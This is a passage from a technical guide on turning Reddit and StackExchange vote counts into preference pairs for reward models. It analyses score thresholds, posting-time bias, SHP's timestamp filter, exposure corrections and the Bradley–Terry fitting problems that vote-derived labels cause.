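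Pushshift's files record when each comment was created and when Pushshift fetched it, and the gap between the two is the age of the score. A builder can use this to find answers with young scores, then drop them or fetch them again. Askell and colleagues took their Reddit pairs from Pushshift, and their description of the method doesn't mention the age of the scores. SHP is probably safer, because it contains only questions from before 2023 and started from each subreddit's highest-scoring questions of all time. Most of those had long since stopped collecting votes.

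### Four rules for the gap

The loosest rule accepts any difference in score. Wang and colleagues use it, and so does SHP in its basic form. A stricter rule sets a minimum score ratio, and Stanford suggests 2 as an example to people who train on SHP. When exposure is equal, a minimum ratio of 2 corresponds to an estimated quality gap of at least log 2, or about 0.69.

Rosset and colleagues require a 30% lead, or a gap of 0.26, but they use it to select questions rather than individual pairs. A question qualifies if it has at least two answers, one of them with positive upvotes, and at least one pair with a 30% lead. They then train on all pairs of answers to that question. If the answers have 100, 70 and 69 upvotes, the question qualifies because of the 100 and 70 pair, but training also includes the 70 and 69 pair. They reduce the effect of close pairs by requiring a smaller margin when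 the vote ratio is small.

Anthropic's formula also works as a gap rule, because Askell and colleagues pair only answers whose rounded scores differ. Rounding groups net votes into the buckets 0, 1, 2–4, 5–10, 11–21, 22–44, 45–89, 90–180 and so on. An answer with 5 votes can therefore be preferred to one with 4, but an answer with 44 can't be preferred to one with 22, even though it has twice as many votes.

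The bucket rule passes every pair whose scores differ by more than a factor of two, because two answers that far apart can't share a bucket. Below that ratio, whether a pair passes is effectively chance, since it depends on where the bucket edges fall. If scores are spread evenly on the log scale, a ratio of 1.5 passes about 58% of the time and a ratio of 1.1 about 14% of the time. The rule reduces the number of close pairs, which may be all its designers wanted, but it doesn't select the best ones to keep.

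Here is what each rule does to the running example. The 30% lead is applied to each pair separately, and the buckets use scores without Reddit's automatic vote:

| Pair | Score ratio | Score difference | Any difference | 30% lead | Ratio of at least 2 | Distinct buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W over X | 2.0 | 60 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| W over Y | 1.3 | 30 | keep | keep | drop | keep |
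| W over Z | 15.0 | 112 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Y over X | 1.5 | 30 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
| X over Z | 7.5 | 52 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Y over Z | 11.3 | 82 | keep | keep | keep | keep |

A ratio of 2 keeps four pairs and the buckets keep five, but which five depends on a single vote. Without the automatic vote, Y has 89 and falls in the 45–89 bucket with X at 59, so the buckets drop Y over X. If a builder forgot to subtract that vote, Y would have 90 and fall in the same bucket as W, so the buckets would drop W over Y instead.

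Three of the four pairs that the ratio rule keeps involve Z, which arrived after 20 hours and may have lost because too few people read it. Differences in exposure produce large ratios, so a high threshold tends to keep the pairs that exposure distorts most. Both strict rules also drop Y over X, the only pair in which the later answer won.

### A large ratio can still be luck

The score ratio ignores the number of votes, so it doesn't measure how sure a label is, though people often treat it as if it did. A simple check is to calculate how often a fair coin would give the winning answer at least as large a lead. If two answers are equally good and have equal exposure, the chance that the first gets at least 1.5 times as many upvotes as the other is 50% when they get five upvotes between them (3 to 2), about 10% when they get 50 (30 to 20), and about five in a million when they get 500 (300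 to 200).

| Upvotes | Score ratio | Score difference | Chance of such a lead by luck | 30% lead | Ratio of at least 2 | Distinct buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | keep | drop | drop |
| 5 and 4 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | drop | drop | keep |
| 30 and 20 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.1 | keep | drop | keep |
| 110 and 100 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.27 | drop | drop | drop |
| 12 and 2 | 6 | 10 | 0.006 | keep | keep | keep |
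| 44 and 22 | 2 | 22 | 0.005 | keep | keep | drop |
| 300 and 200 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.000005 | keep | drop | drop |

None of the rules keeps and drops pairs in line with the luck column. The buckets keep 5 against 4, a gap that chance could easily produce, but drop 300 against 200, as does a minimum ratio of 2.

The ratio is most misleading on questions with few votes. If two equally good answers share six votes, 69% of the time one gets at least twice as many as the other. If they share 60 votes, that happens only about 1% of the time. A ratio threshold therefore accepts many gaps that are due to chance when votes are few, and Wang and colleagues found that most StackExchange answers have fewer than 10 upvotes.

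A score difference has the opposite weakness, because chance produces larger differences as votes accumulate. Two equally good answers that split six votes can never be ten apart, but if they split 600, they end up at least ten apart about 70% of the time. A minimum difference also selects popular questions. When twice as many people read a question, every answer's expected score doubles and so do the differences, while the ratios stay the same. Stanford points out that scores are relative because busier subreddits and questions produce higher ones.

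Dividing the difference by the square root of the total gives a measure that does track luck:

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

The score is 0.4 for 3 votes against 2, 1.4 for 30 against 20, and 4.5 for 300 against 200. With a minimum score of about 1.6, roughly one in ten pairs of equally good answers would pass by chance, counting wins for either answer. This rate is about the same for any number of votes, unless there are very few. All six pairs in the running example pass, including W over Y at 2.1 and Y over X at 2.5.

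The measure has two weaknesses. First, it needs the total number of votes, including downvotes, which net scores hide. If X and Y each had 100 hidden downvotes, the z for Y's lead over X would drop from 2.5 to 1.3. Second, z does not account for exposure. W's lead over Z has a z of about 10, even though a larger readership could explain the whole lead. Builders who want a lead that is both real and large can set a minimum z and a minimum ratio, but neither will remove an exposure effect.

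### What a threshold does to the Bradley–Terry fit

All of these rules treat the two answers alike, regardless of which one won. They still violate the assumption that selection is unrelated to the outcome, because the better answer tends to win by more.

Suppose A's true share of the votes is 55%, which corresponds to a quality gap of 0.2, and the two answers get 30 votes in total. A wins the majority 64% of the time, B wins it 23% of the time, and they tie about 12% of the time. A wins 74% of the untied results, which implies a gap of 1.0. That is already too large, because majority labels exaggerate a small lead in votes.

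Now the builder keeps only pairs with a vote ratio of at least 2, so the winner needs at least 20 of the 30 votes. A reaches that threshold 13.5% of the time and B 1.4%. The dataset therefore includes 21% of A's wins and 6% of B's. A gets 91% of the labels, and the implied gap is 2.3, more than ten times the true gap.

The threshold helps a builder who wants the reward model to rank answers correctly, because it raises the share of labels that are correct from 74% to 91%. With hard labels, however, it also makes the model's quality values a worse match for readers' actual preferences, and it discards about 85% of the pairs.

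### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In 2023 Stanford tested a minimum score ratio on r/askculinary, a subreddit for cooking questions that supplies 45,710 of SHP's training pairs. It trained two versions of FLAN-T5-xl, a 2022 Google language model with about three billion parameters. One was trained on the subreddit's data as usual, and the other only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with no more than five pairs from each question.

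The second version did better on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, including those below 2, even though it had never trained on pairs with ratios below 2. It did about as well on the rest. Noisy labels could explain this. Close pairs often have the wrong label, and each wrong label pulls the weights in the wrong direction, so a model can learn more from a smaller, cleaner set.

But the experiment introduced a ratio threshold and a limit of five pairs per question at the same time. Stanford warns that a model can easily overfit by memorising particular answers, because the same answer appears in many pairs. The limit reduces that risk even without the threshold. Finding out which change helped would take four runs on equal numbers of pairs: one with neither change, one with only the threshold, one with only the limit and one with both.

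The test labels also came from votes, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model predicts readers' preferences. If readers favour one answer by 60 to 40 and only five of them vote, the favoured answer wins the majority 68% of the time, so a model that always picked the answer readers favour would score 68% on such pairs. Learning to predict exposure would also raise a model's score. Stanford advises reporting accuracy as a curve over score ratios instead of as one number, which at least separates the close pairs from the clear ones.

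Wang and colleagues ran a different test in 2025. They sorted StackExchange pairs into four groups by score difference and measured accuracy on five outside benchmarks, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Benchmark | Difference of 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
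| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

PPE-Human consists of people's choices between chatbot replies, and PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench both cover chat, safety, and reasoning or code, and include answers with deliberate flaws.

Wang and colleagues conclude that score differences do not affect performance. That is about right on average, since the means of the four groups run from 70.3 to 71.3, but two benchmarks fit the conclusion less well. RewardBench scores rise from 79.9 for the smallest differences to 85.5 for differences of 6–10, while RM-Bench scores fall steadily from 75.2 to 71.1 as the differences grow. These shifts are larger than those the same researchers found when they trained on different subject areas of StackExchange,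 where RewardBench varied by 2.4 points and RM-Bench by 2.7. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell how much of the shifts is noise.

Subject matter may explain part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues also trained models only on Stack Overflow or only on the mathematics site, and these too did a little worse on RewardBench and a little better on RM-Bench than the model trained on all of StackExchange. If small differences are more common on those two sites, the results for differences of 1–2 are partly due to subject matter. A minimum difference of 11 also selects busy questions, which are unlikely to be a random sample of topics.

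### Why both results can hold

WorldPM measured the gap between scores as a difference, while Stanford measured it as a ratio. A difference of 1 or 2 includes 102 against 101, where the ratio is nearly 1, and also 2 against 1 or 3 against 1, where it is at least 2. Since most StackExchange answers have few votes, pairs with these higher ratios are probably common in WorldPM's lowest group. Many of them would have passed Stanford's threshold, so the result for that group is weak evidence about ratios.

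The lowest group also contains pairs with equal votes, where the one-point difference came from the asker accepting one answer. Those labels reflect the asker's choice rather than a one-vote lead, so they could raise the group's accuracy if askers choose well.

The tests also differ. Stanford tested whether the model could predict votes on new questions from the same cooking forum. Wang and colleagues tested whether what the model had learned from StackExchange carried over to chatbot replies. A rule that removes noise specific to one forum may help a lot on the first test and hardly at all on the second. Scale may matter too, because random errors in the labels tend to average out over enough pairs, while a bias that pushes the labels in one direction would not.

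The website could be the most important difference. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. The model trained on StackExchange scored higher than the one trained on Reddit on all five benchmarks, including 84.4 to 77.0 on RewardBench and 76.7 to 59.5 on RMB. The 17-point gap on RMB is about three times the largest effect of the score difference, which was 5.6 points. So a finding about small score differences on StackExchange may not hold on Reddit, where the labels seem to reflect less of what these benchmarks measure.

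*AIR* (2025) adds evidence from rated responses, which don't have the exposure problem that vote counts do. It trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, and found that a moderate difference between the two ratings worked well. With the distribution of differences held steady, pairs with higher ratings worked better, so a pair rated 9 and 7 was more useful than one rated 3 and 1. Training on pairs whose better response was rated at least 8 gave scores 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs where it was rated 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests. *AIR* attributes this to high-rated pairs containing two competent but distinguishable responses, while low-rated pairs can amplify the noise of poor responses.

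Setting a high minimum score would be the wrong way to apply this to votes, because 9 votes may only reflect how many people read the answer, whereas a rating of 9 means that a judge thought the response was very good. To imitate the high-rated pairs, a builder would have to compare each answer's score with what is normal for its forum and the age of the question. Even then, the gain might not carry over to a reward model, which has to recognise bad answers as well as rank good ones.

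On present evidence, a builder with millions of StackExchange pairs has little reason to discard those with small score differences. For Reddit, only one experiment, from 2023, supports using a ratio threshold, and it made another change at the same time. It is best to keep the Reddit pairs with their raw scores and retrieval times, and to compare several thresholds on a test set whose labels don't come from votes.

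## Correcting for when each answer was posted

A score threshold can't distinguish a better answer from one that more people saw. Vote datasets rarely record how many people saw an answer, but they usually record when it was posted. Stanford uses posting times to decide which pairs to keep in its SHP dataset. This makes each label more trustworthy, but it also means that the later answer wins every pair.

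### Why earlier answers collect more votes

Anyone who opens a page before the second answer appears can only vote on the first, and those early votes can then attract more.

The effects of an answer's position and its displayed vote total are hard to separate, because the sites use the total to set the position. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate them on StackExchange's sites for English, mathematics and general computing. They used instrumental variables, a technique from economics that relies on finding something that shifts an answer's position without affecting its votes in any other way. Compared with their estimates, ordinary regression understated the effect of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

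On Reddit, the early advantage varies by forum. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that a comment's timing always mattered, but much more in some subreddits than in others.

Early answers may get more votes partly because they are better. Burghardt and colleagues' study of 250 StackExchange communities cites earlier work which found that the first answers on Stack Overflow tended to come from users with higher reputation. If those users also write better answers, a correction that removes the whole early advantage also removes some of the vote difference that reflects quality.

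### The timestamp filter

SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring answer was posted later. Stanford reasons that an earlier answer may have a higher score because it was more visible, whereas a later answer that still scores higher is "ostensibly more preferred". According to the dataset card, ELI5, a Reddit dataset that Facebook released in 2019, doesn't contain enough information to infer preferences because it has scores but no posting times.

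The card's numbered rules state the filter backwards. Rule 1 says that the preferred answer, A, "was written no later than B", which describes an earlier winner, and the SHP-2 card repeats the mistake. The prose in both cards explains the filter correctly. Both also describe a field called seconds_difference, which is never negative and records how long after the losing answer the winning one appeared. In the SHP-2 card's sample row, an answer with a score of 5 beats one with a score of 2 that appeared 23,048 seconds (about 6.4 hours) earlier.

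Rebuilding the dataset from rule 1 as printed gives the wrong pairs. In the running example, the rule keeps the five pairs in which the earlier answer won and drops Y over X, the only pair that the real filter keeps. In a downloaded copy, the sign of the winner's creation time minus the loser's shows which filter was applied.

SHP's other selection rules treat the two answers alike:

- The question must be a text post from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. It must have no edits and no adult-content mark.
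- The asker can't be a moderator or have a deleted account. The same goes for the authors of the answers, who also can't be the asker.
- Each answer needs a score of at least 2, and Stanford collected at most 50 answers per question.

Stanford started with the 1,000 top-scoring questions in each subreddit and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar ones for each, which gave up to 7,500 questions per subreddit.

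The rule against edits also concerns timing. If the asker rewrites a question between two answers, the answers respond to different texts. SHP-2 relaxes the rule for StackExchange by allowing edits made before the answers. It also lowers the minimum question score there to 5 and drops the limit of 50 answers.

### Why a later winner is stronger evidence

For a later and an earlier answer, the Poisson model puts the quality gap at

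r_late − r_early = log(votes_late / votes_early) + log(E_early / E_late)

apart from random variation in the votes. If the later answer had no more exposure than the earlier one, the last term is zero or positive, so the vote lead understates the quality lead. Y's lead over X, for example, is log(89/59), or 0.41, without the authors' automatic votes. If 1.5 times as many people saw X, the real gap is about 0.82. For W's lead over X, the correction goes the other way. The votes suggest a gap of 0.70, and W's head start reduces it by an unknown amount, possibly to below zero.

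A simple example shows how much the filter can help. Suppose that in every pair, the better answer is upvoted by twice as large a share of its readers as the weaker one, and is equally likely to have been posted first or second. The earlier answer has three times as many readers. On average, the weaker answer gets three votes if it was posted first and one if it was posted second, while the better answer gets six or two. Without the filter, the higher-scoring answer is the better one in 67% of untied pairs. With the filter, this rises to 96%, but only 14% of the untied pairs remain.

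### When more people saw the later answer

The filter works only if the later answer had no more exposure than the earlier one. This is true when the two answers are equally prominent on the page, because anyone who visits after both are posted can see both, and the earlier answer also had the visitors who came before. But a better place on the page can give the later answer more exposure.

Reddit readers can sort answers by "new", which puts the latest first. The "best" order ranks answers by their share of upvotes, adjusted for small samples, so a recent answer with 10 upvotes and no downvotes can appear above an older one with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes.

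Sorting by score can also favour the later answer once it has overtaken the earlier one. In the Stack Overflow data on tied answers, a place on the page seemed to bring about 1.6 times as many votes as the place just below it. Suppose that 10% of readers come while the earlier answer is alone, and that the later answer then gets a few lucky votes and moves almost at once to the top. If a reader's attention counts as 1.6 for the upper place and 1 for the lower, the later answer's exposure is 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44. The earlier answer's is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.06, so the later answer has 36% more. Under these assumptions, the later answer gets more exposure unless more than about 27% of the readers came before it appeared.

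A second wave of readers makes this more likely, because the early visitors become a smaller share of the total. According to *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, questions on r/AskReddit often stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more and may attract several bursts of readers, each bringing new comments and votes. SHP doesn't include r/AskReddit, but a popular question in any subreddit could get a second wave. If the second audience has different tastes, the two vote totals also partly reflect different readers' preferences.

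On StackExchange, a new answer or an edit moves a question back to the top of the site's list of active questions, so a late answer can bring in a second wave of readers. These readers can also see the earlier answers, but some have read the page before and return only to read what is new.

Early snapshots can also let the wrong pairs through the filter. Suppose an archive recorded W's score early, at 20, and X's a month later, at 60. X would pass as the later answer with the higher score, although W eventually finished with 120. Fetching both scores at the same time avoids this error. If both are fetched early, the later answer has had even less time to collect votes, so a win is more convincing.

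The filter is probably most reliable when many readers had already visited and left before the later answer was posted. Dataset builders can use the seconds_difference field to require a minimum delay, but a three-hour delay covers a larger share of readers on a question that people stop reading within a day than on one they find through search engines for years.

### What the filter throws away

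In the running example, the filter keeps only the pair Y over X. Stanford's suggested minimum ratio of 2 would remove that pair too, leaving the question with no pairs.

The filter also prevents the first answer to a question from winning a pair and the last from losing one, except when answers are posted in the same second. W has the highest score in the example, but it could enter the dataset only if a later answer had outscored it, and then only as the loser. If experts tend to answer first, as the work on Stack Overflow suggests, many of the best answers on such a forum are either dropped or labeled as the less preferred answer. This may hurt the StackExchange part of SHP-2 more than the Reddit part.

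When votes are few, the filter keeps some pairs that the later answer won by chance. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the earlier one gets three votes on average and the later one gets one. The later answer wins about 9% of the time. The filter drops the 78% of cases in which the earlier answer wins, and the remaining 13% are ties. Every pair it keeps is labeled with a preference that readers don't have. SHP's minimum score of 2 lowers the 9% to about 6%, because it removes the pairs in which the earlier answer got no votes. With averages of 30 and 10 votes, the later answer would win only about 0.04% of the time. A minimum score difference complements the filter well, at least on Reddit, because most of the false wins at low counts there are by a single vote.

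### When the winner is always the later answer

The filter keeps a pair only if the later answer won, which is an extreme form of *selection on the outcome*. Anything in the text that reveals which answer came later therefore predicts the label.

Later answers can contain many signs that they were posted later. An author may write "as others have said", correct a mistake in an earlier answer, or combine the best points from several. Some of these features make an answer more useful, so a reward model should learn to score them higher. But the filter would make them more common among preferred answers even if readers didn't care about them.

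Suppose the phrase "as others have said" appears in 4% of later answers and 1% of earlier ones, and has no effect on voters. When only one answer in a pair contains the phrase, that answer is the later one about 80% of the time. It therefore also wins about 80% of the time in the filtered data, and the reward model learns to score answers with the phrase higher by log 4, or about 1.4. A chatbot trained on that reward could start referring to other answers that don't exist.

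Without the filter, the phrase would have a bias in the opposite direction. If earlier answers win 75% of all pairs, an answer with the phrase wins only about 35% of the time, which gives a gap of −0.6.

The signs that an answer was posted late are in its text, so shuffling which answer is A and which is B doesn't remove them. A held-out test set that went through the same filter doesn't reveal the problem either. Stanford reports that FLAN-T5-xl reaches 72–73% accuracy on SHP's test pairs, and between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising late answers. Training a model on unfiltered pairs to predict from the text alone which answer came later would show how much the text reveals about posting order. Reversing the time rule is another useful test of a finished dataset.

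A dataset builder can drop pairs in which an answer plainly refers to another, but content borrowed from another answer is harder to detect. Including some pairs in which the earlier answer won may work better, provided its lead is too large to result from longer exposure alone.

### Leaving the scores uncorrected

Askell and colleagues describe no correction for posting time in their Reddit pairs, and neither do Wang and colleagues for WorldPM. Using uncorrected scores avoids selection on the outcome and keeps far more data, but the labels then include the full advantage of being posted early.

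Posting time may distort vote counts less on StackExchange than on Reddit. Burghardt and colleagues found that neither an answer's age nor its chronological order was a particularly important predictor of the next vote there. But their regression also included the answer's place on the page and its score before the vote. Early answers gain much of their advantage through those two factors, so a small remaining effect of time doesn't mean that posting early matters little overall.

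Posting time could explain some of StackExchange's lead over Reddit in the WorldPM comparison, but so could differences in subjects, voters and moderation. To measure the correction's effect, a study would need to compare equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered pairs from the same forum, using test labels that don't come from votes.

### Pairing answers that appeared close together

A builder can instead limit the time between the two answers and keep the pair regardless of which has more votes. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) similarly compared only comments from a limited window within a discussion, for a task that involved ranking Reddit comments.

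Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used this approach at a much larger scale to train DialogRPT, a set of models that rank replies in a conversation. The two replies in a pair had to respond to the same text and appear no more than one hour apart. The winner's score also had to exceed the loser's by a set amount, measured in both points and percentile rank. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could appear in a pair only as the loser. They trained on Reddit data from 2011 and 2012, which gave 40.7 million pairs based on votes.

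The code that Microsoft Research published with the models uses the same one-hour limit for training and validation. According to its instructions, however, the minimum score gap for the vote-based model, 20 points and half the percentile scale, applies only to validation. Anyone reproducing DialogRPT should therefore apply the time limit to the training pairs and check the code before applying the score gap.

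In the running example, the one-hour rule keeps only the pair W over X, because those two answers appeared 50 minutes apart. The timestamp filter drops that pair.

An hour can still make a considerable difference. If the number of readers still to come halves every three hours, an answer posted an hour earlier gets 26% more potential voters. In the earlier majority calculation, a 22% difference was enough to decide almost every hard label when two equally good answers shared 1,001 votes. If the number halves only every 12 hours, the advantage is 6%. A builder with plenty of data could shorten the window to ten minutes on fast-moving forums. On StackExchange, even a one-hour window may leave few pairs, since the median question in the study of 250 communities waited 2.77 hours for its first answer.

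### Estimating exposure from posting time

If a builder knew how the readership of a question declines, dividing each answer's votes by the share of readers who came after it appeared would correct for the missing time. Here are the upvotes from the running example, without the automatic votes, adjusted on the assumption that the number of readers still to come halves every 12, 6 or 3 hours:

| Readers to come halve every | W | X | Y | Z | Order |
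|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 119 | 59 | 89 | 7 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 12 hours | 120 | 63 | 106 | 22 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 6 hours | 121 | 66 | 126 | 71 | Y, W, Z, X |
| 3 hours | 124 | 74 | 178 | 711 | Z, Y, W, X |

Z has only seven votes, and it moves from last to first as the assumed decline gets faster. An error in the estimated decline therefore distorts the ranking of very late answers the most. Only Y over X and W over X hold in every row. The timestamp filter finds Y over X, and the one-hour window finds W over X. Keeping only the pairs whose order stays the same at every plausible rate of decline would give both, one with a later winner and one with an earlier winner.

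To estimate the decline, one could plot average votes against posting time, much as Gao and colleagues do for replies to the same comment. But the curve also falls if later answers are worse, and treating the whole fall as lost exposure would then overcorrect. Stoddard avoided this problem by using repeated observations of each item, which isn't possible with only a final score.

The usual training loss can't use the exposure term unchanged, because the term applies to a single vote, while a hard label records which answer got the majority of votes.

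More elaborate methods use the sequence of votes. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2016) introduced the Chinese Voting Process, which predicts each vote from the votes before it. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, extended this idea to correct for herding and position together. Their model gives the log-odds that a vote is positive as

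quality + λ · (share of earlier votes that were positive) + ν · (relative length) + β / (1 + rank)

where rank is the answer's place on the page. After fitting the model to StackExchange votes, they estimate how people would have voted if the answer had appeared with typical ranks and vote histories.

Liu and colleagues compared the resulting order of answers with ratings from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that read each answer and its comments. In about 81% of the 120 largest communities, their order agreed with GPT-4o's ratings better than the order by net score did. The average rank correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.26 on the politics site and from 0.06 to 0.18 on Ask Ubuntu. The agreement is still weak, however, and GPT-4o's ratings are only a stand-in for quality.

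This method doesn't solve the problem of late answers, because it models whether a vote is positive, not whether a reader votes at all. In one test, two answers got three upvotes each, one always in first place and the other always in second. The model rated them 0.466 and 0.486. The lower answer gets a little credit for winning votes from a worse position, but the model doesn't estimate how many readers never scrolled that far or left before the answer appeared. Liu and colleagues list the lack of data on people who read an answer without voting as a limitation of their work.

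### Counting votes cast after both answers existed

StackExchange's vote records allow a more direct correction. For each pair, the builder compares only the votes cast after the later answer was posted. Both answers then have the same amount of time to collect votes, and either one can be labeled as preferred.

The public records give only the date of each vote. Cool Fool (2019) asked for exact vote times on StackExchange's own discussion site, and a reply showed that every vote in the public database has a time of midnight. The safe rule is therefore to start counting votes on the day after the later answer was posted.

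Suppose one answer appears on March 3 and another on March 5:

| Votes | Answer of March 3 | Answer of March 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to and including March 5 | 12 | 3 |
| From March 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 32 | 27 |

The earlier answer leads in the uncorrected totals, and the timestamp filter drops the pair. From March 6 onwards, the later answer received 24 votes to the earlier answer's 20, which gives an estimated quality gap of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.30. This estimate is too uncertain for a hard label, but the vote split is good evidence that the earlier answer's lead came from its head start.

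Losing the first day can mean losing many votes, because many questions get most of their attention then. The method suits questions that keep drawing readers over months or years. The missing times also limit methods that depend on the order of votes. Liu and colleagues sort votes by timestamp, but the public data gives only dates, so the order of votes within a day is unknown.

Counting this way gives both answers the same amount of time to collect votes, but not the same position on the page. When the later answer appears, the earlier one may already have 12 votes and the top place, which can bring it more votes. A win by the later answer is therefore still more convincing than a win by the earlier one, though the bias should be smaller than when total votes are compared. Dev and colleagues also divide StackExchange votes at a cut-off time to measure how an answer's early votes and position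 affect its later votes. Their results suggest that the remaining effect of position could be substantial.

Acceptance needs a separate correction. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it, although the acceptance mark was the only visible change. Liu and colleagues discard the votes an accepted answer received after acceptance. In a comparison of raw counts, this would penalise the accepted answer because the other answer keeps its later votes, so it is better to stop counting votes for both answers on the day before acceptance.

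*Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) notes that Reddit's API gives the total votes on a post or comment but not individual votes with their times, so the votes cast after a later answer arrived can't be counted directly. A builder who collects new questions as they appear could record every score whenever another answer arrives, then subtract that score from the final one. This isn't possible for old Reddit data, where the options are the timestamp filter, a short window, or keeping only pairs whose preference label stays the same across a range of exposure estimates.

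For StackExchange, counting only the votes cast after both answers were posted looks like the best starting point, because it requires no guess about readership and doesn't fix the winner in advance. A recent copy of the records is available in the Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial upload that replaces the discontinued official release on the Internet Archive. The uploaders warn that the company began inserting false data into its dumps with the June 30, 2025 release. They had found none in the December release when they posted it, but they maintain a list of known patterns. A builder should check any copy against that list before counting votes.

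## Choosing how many pairs to take from one question

A question with n answers and no tied scores gives n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs, ten give 45, and 50 give 1,225. Some dataset builders take one pair from each question and others take them all. Information grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, and picking pairs poorly can bias the quality values.

### 1,225 pairs from one ranking

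When 50 answers are sorted by score, 49 labels are enough to describe the whole ranking, each recording that one answer beat the next. The other 1,176 labels follow from those 49.

Errors in the labels are also correlated, because every answer appears in 49 pairs. If a few lucky votes lift an answer from 30th place to 10th, 20 labels change at once. If three answers are equally good and A beats B, the chance that A also beats C is two in three, because A's win over B is a sign that A was lucky.

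Suppose 25 of the 50 answers contain a code sample and voters don't care about code samples. Then 625 pairs compare an answer with a sample to one without. The share of these pairs won by answers with a sample has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, because all the pairs come from one ranking. If they were independent coin tosses, it would be 2 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a share of 58%, which would look like overwhelming evidence for code samples if the pairs were treated as independent.

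By this measure, the 625 pairs are worth about 37 independent comparisons. Matching the same answers into 25 pairs with no answer in common would give 25 independent comparisons, so using every pair gives about 50% more, even though there are 25 times as many pairs.

### Why the labels never form a cycle

As in the running example, labels from one list of scores can't form a cycle, because the scores already put the answers in a single order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the ways human preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, and traces them to different attributes deciding different comparisons. The absence of cycles in a vote-derived dataset isn't evidence that the answers lie on a single scale of quality, because random scores wouldn't produce cycles either.

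Vote totals can hide a real cycle. Imagine 100 readers who each upvote only their favourite of three answers:

| Readers | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A |
| 32 | C, A, B |

When 100 readers compare two answers at a time, 67 prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A. The scores for A, B and C are 35, 33 and 32, so the dataset records A as preferred to C, even though 65 of the 100 readers prefer C.

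The lack of cycles is evidence against the assumption that the comparisons are independent. Suppose quality lies on a single scale, with A, B and C one unit apart, and a separate judge decides each pair. The three labels then form a cycle about 13% of the time. With 50 equally good answers, independent judges would produce about 4,900 cycles of three on average, while labels derived from a list of scores would contain none.

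Counting only the votes cast after both answers existed can produce preference labels that form a cycle, because different pairs then have different starting dates. For example, A can beat B on votes from March 4 onwards, while B beats C and C beats A on votes from March 6 onwards.

### Ford's condition

Labels without cycles also leave the Bradley–Terry model with no finite best fit. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives Ford's 1957 condition that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. When this condition holds, the best-fitting quality values exist and are unique, apart from a constant added to all of them.

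The running example fails. Put W in one group and X, Y and Z in the other, and nothing in the second group has beaten W, so raising W's quality value always improves the fit. The same goes for the spacing of the whole list. If W, Y, X and Z stand at equal distances, the total loss on the six labels falls as the distance grows:

| Distance between neighbours | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 1.24 |
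| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

The loss never reaches zero, so increasing the distance always lowers it. Every other question also fails Ford's condition, whichever of its pairs the builder keeps, because the condition requires cycles, which are chains of wins that lead back to where they started. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) explains that if the likelihood has no maximum, there are no estimates of the strengths.

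Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how much harm a single comparison can do. In their example, option 1 has a true quality value of 1, and options 2 and 3 have 0. The data compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The fitted gap between options 1 and 2 is about right. The fitted gap between options 1 and 3 is infinite, and 27% of the time it points the wrong way, so that option 3 looks best of all. In a vote-derived dataset, nearly every pair is compared only once, like options 1 and 3.

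A neural reward model still trains on such data, mainly because the weights that produce W's quality value must also fit every other question. If W wins because it has a worked example, increasing the weight on worked examples also raises r for answers elsewhere that had one and lost. A feature therefore needs both wins and losses across many questions. If worked examples win 730 of the 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has one, the fitted gap settles near 1.

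But a model with billions of weights can also learn to recognise W, which wins every pair it appears in. Brief training and regularisation, which covers methods that discourage extreme fits, both limit this. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* uses both on StackExchange data. It makes one pass over 100,000 pairs and trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. It also applies dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the adapter's input at each step. For an answer the model has memorised, the size of the gap then depends more on how long training ran than on what readers preferred.

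### From a ranking to pairs

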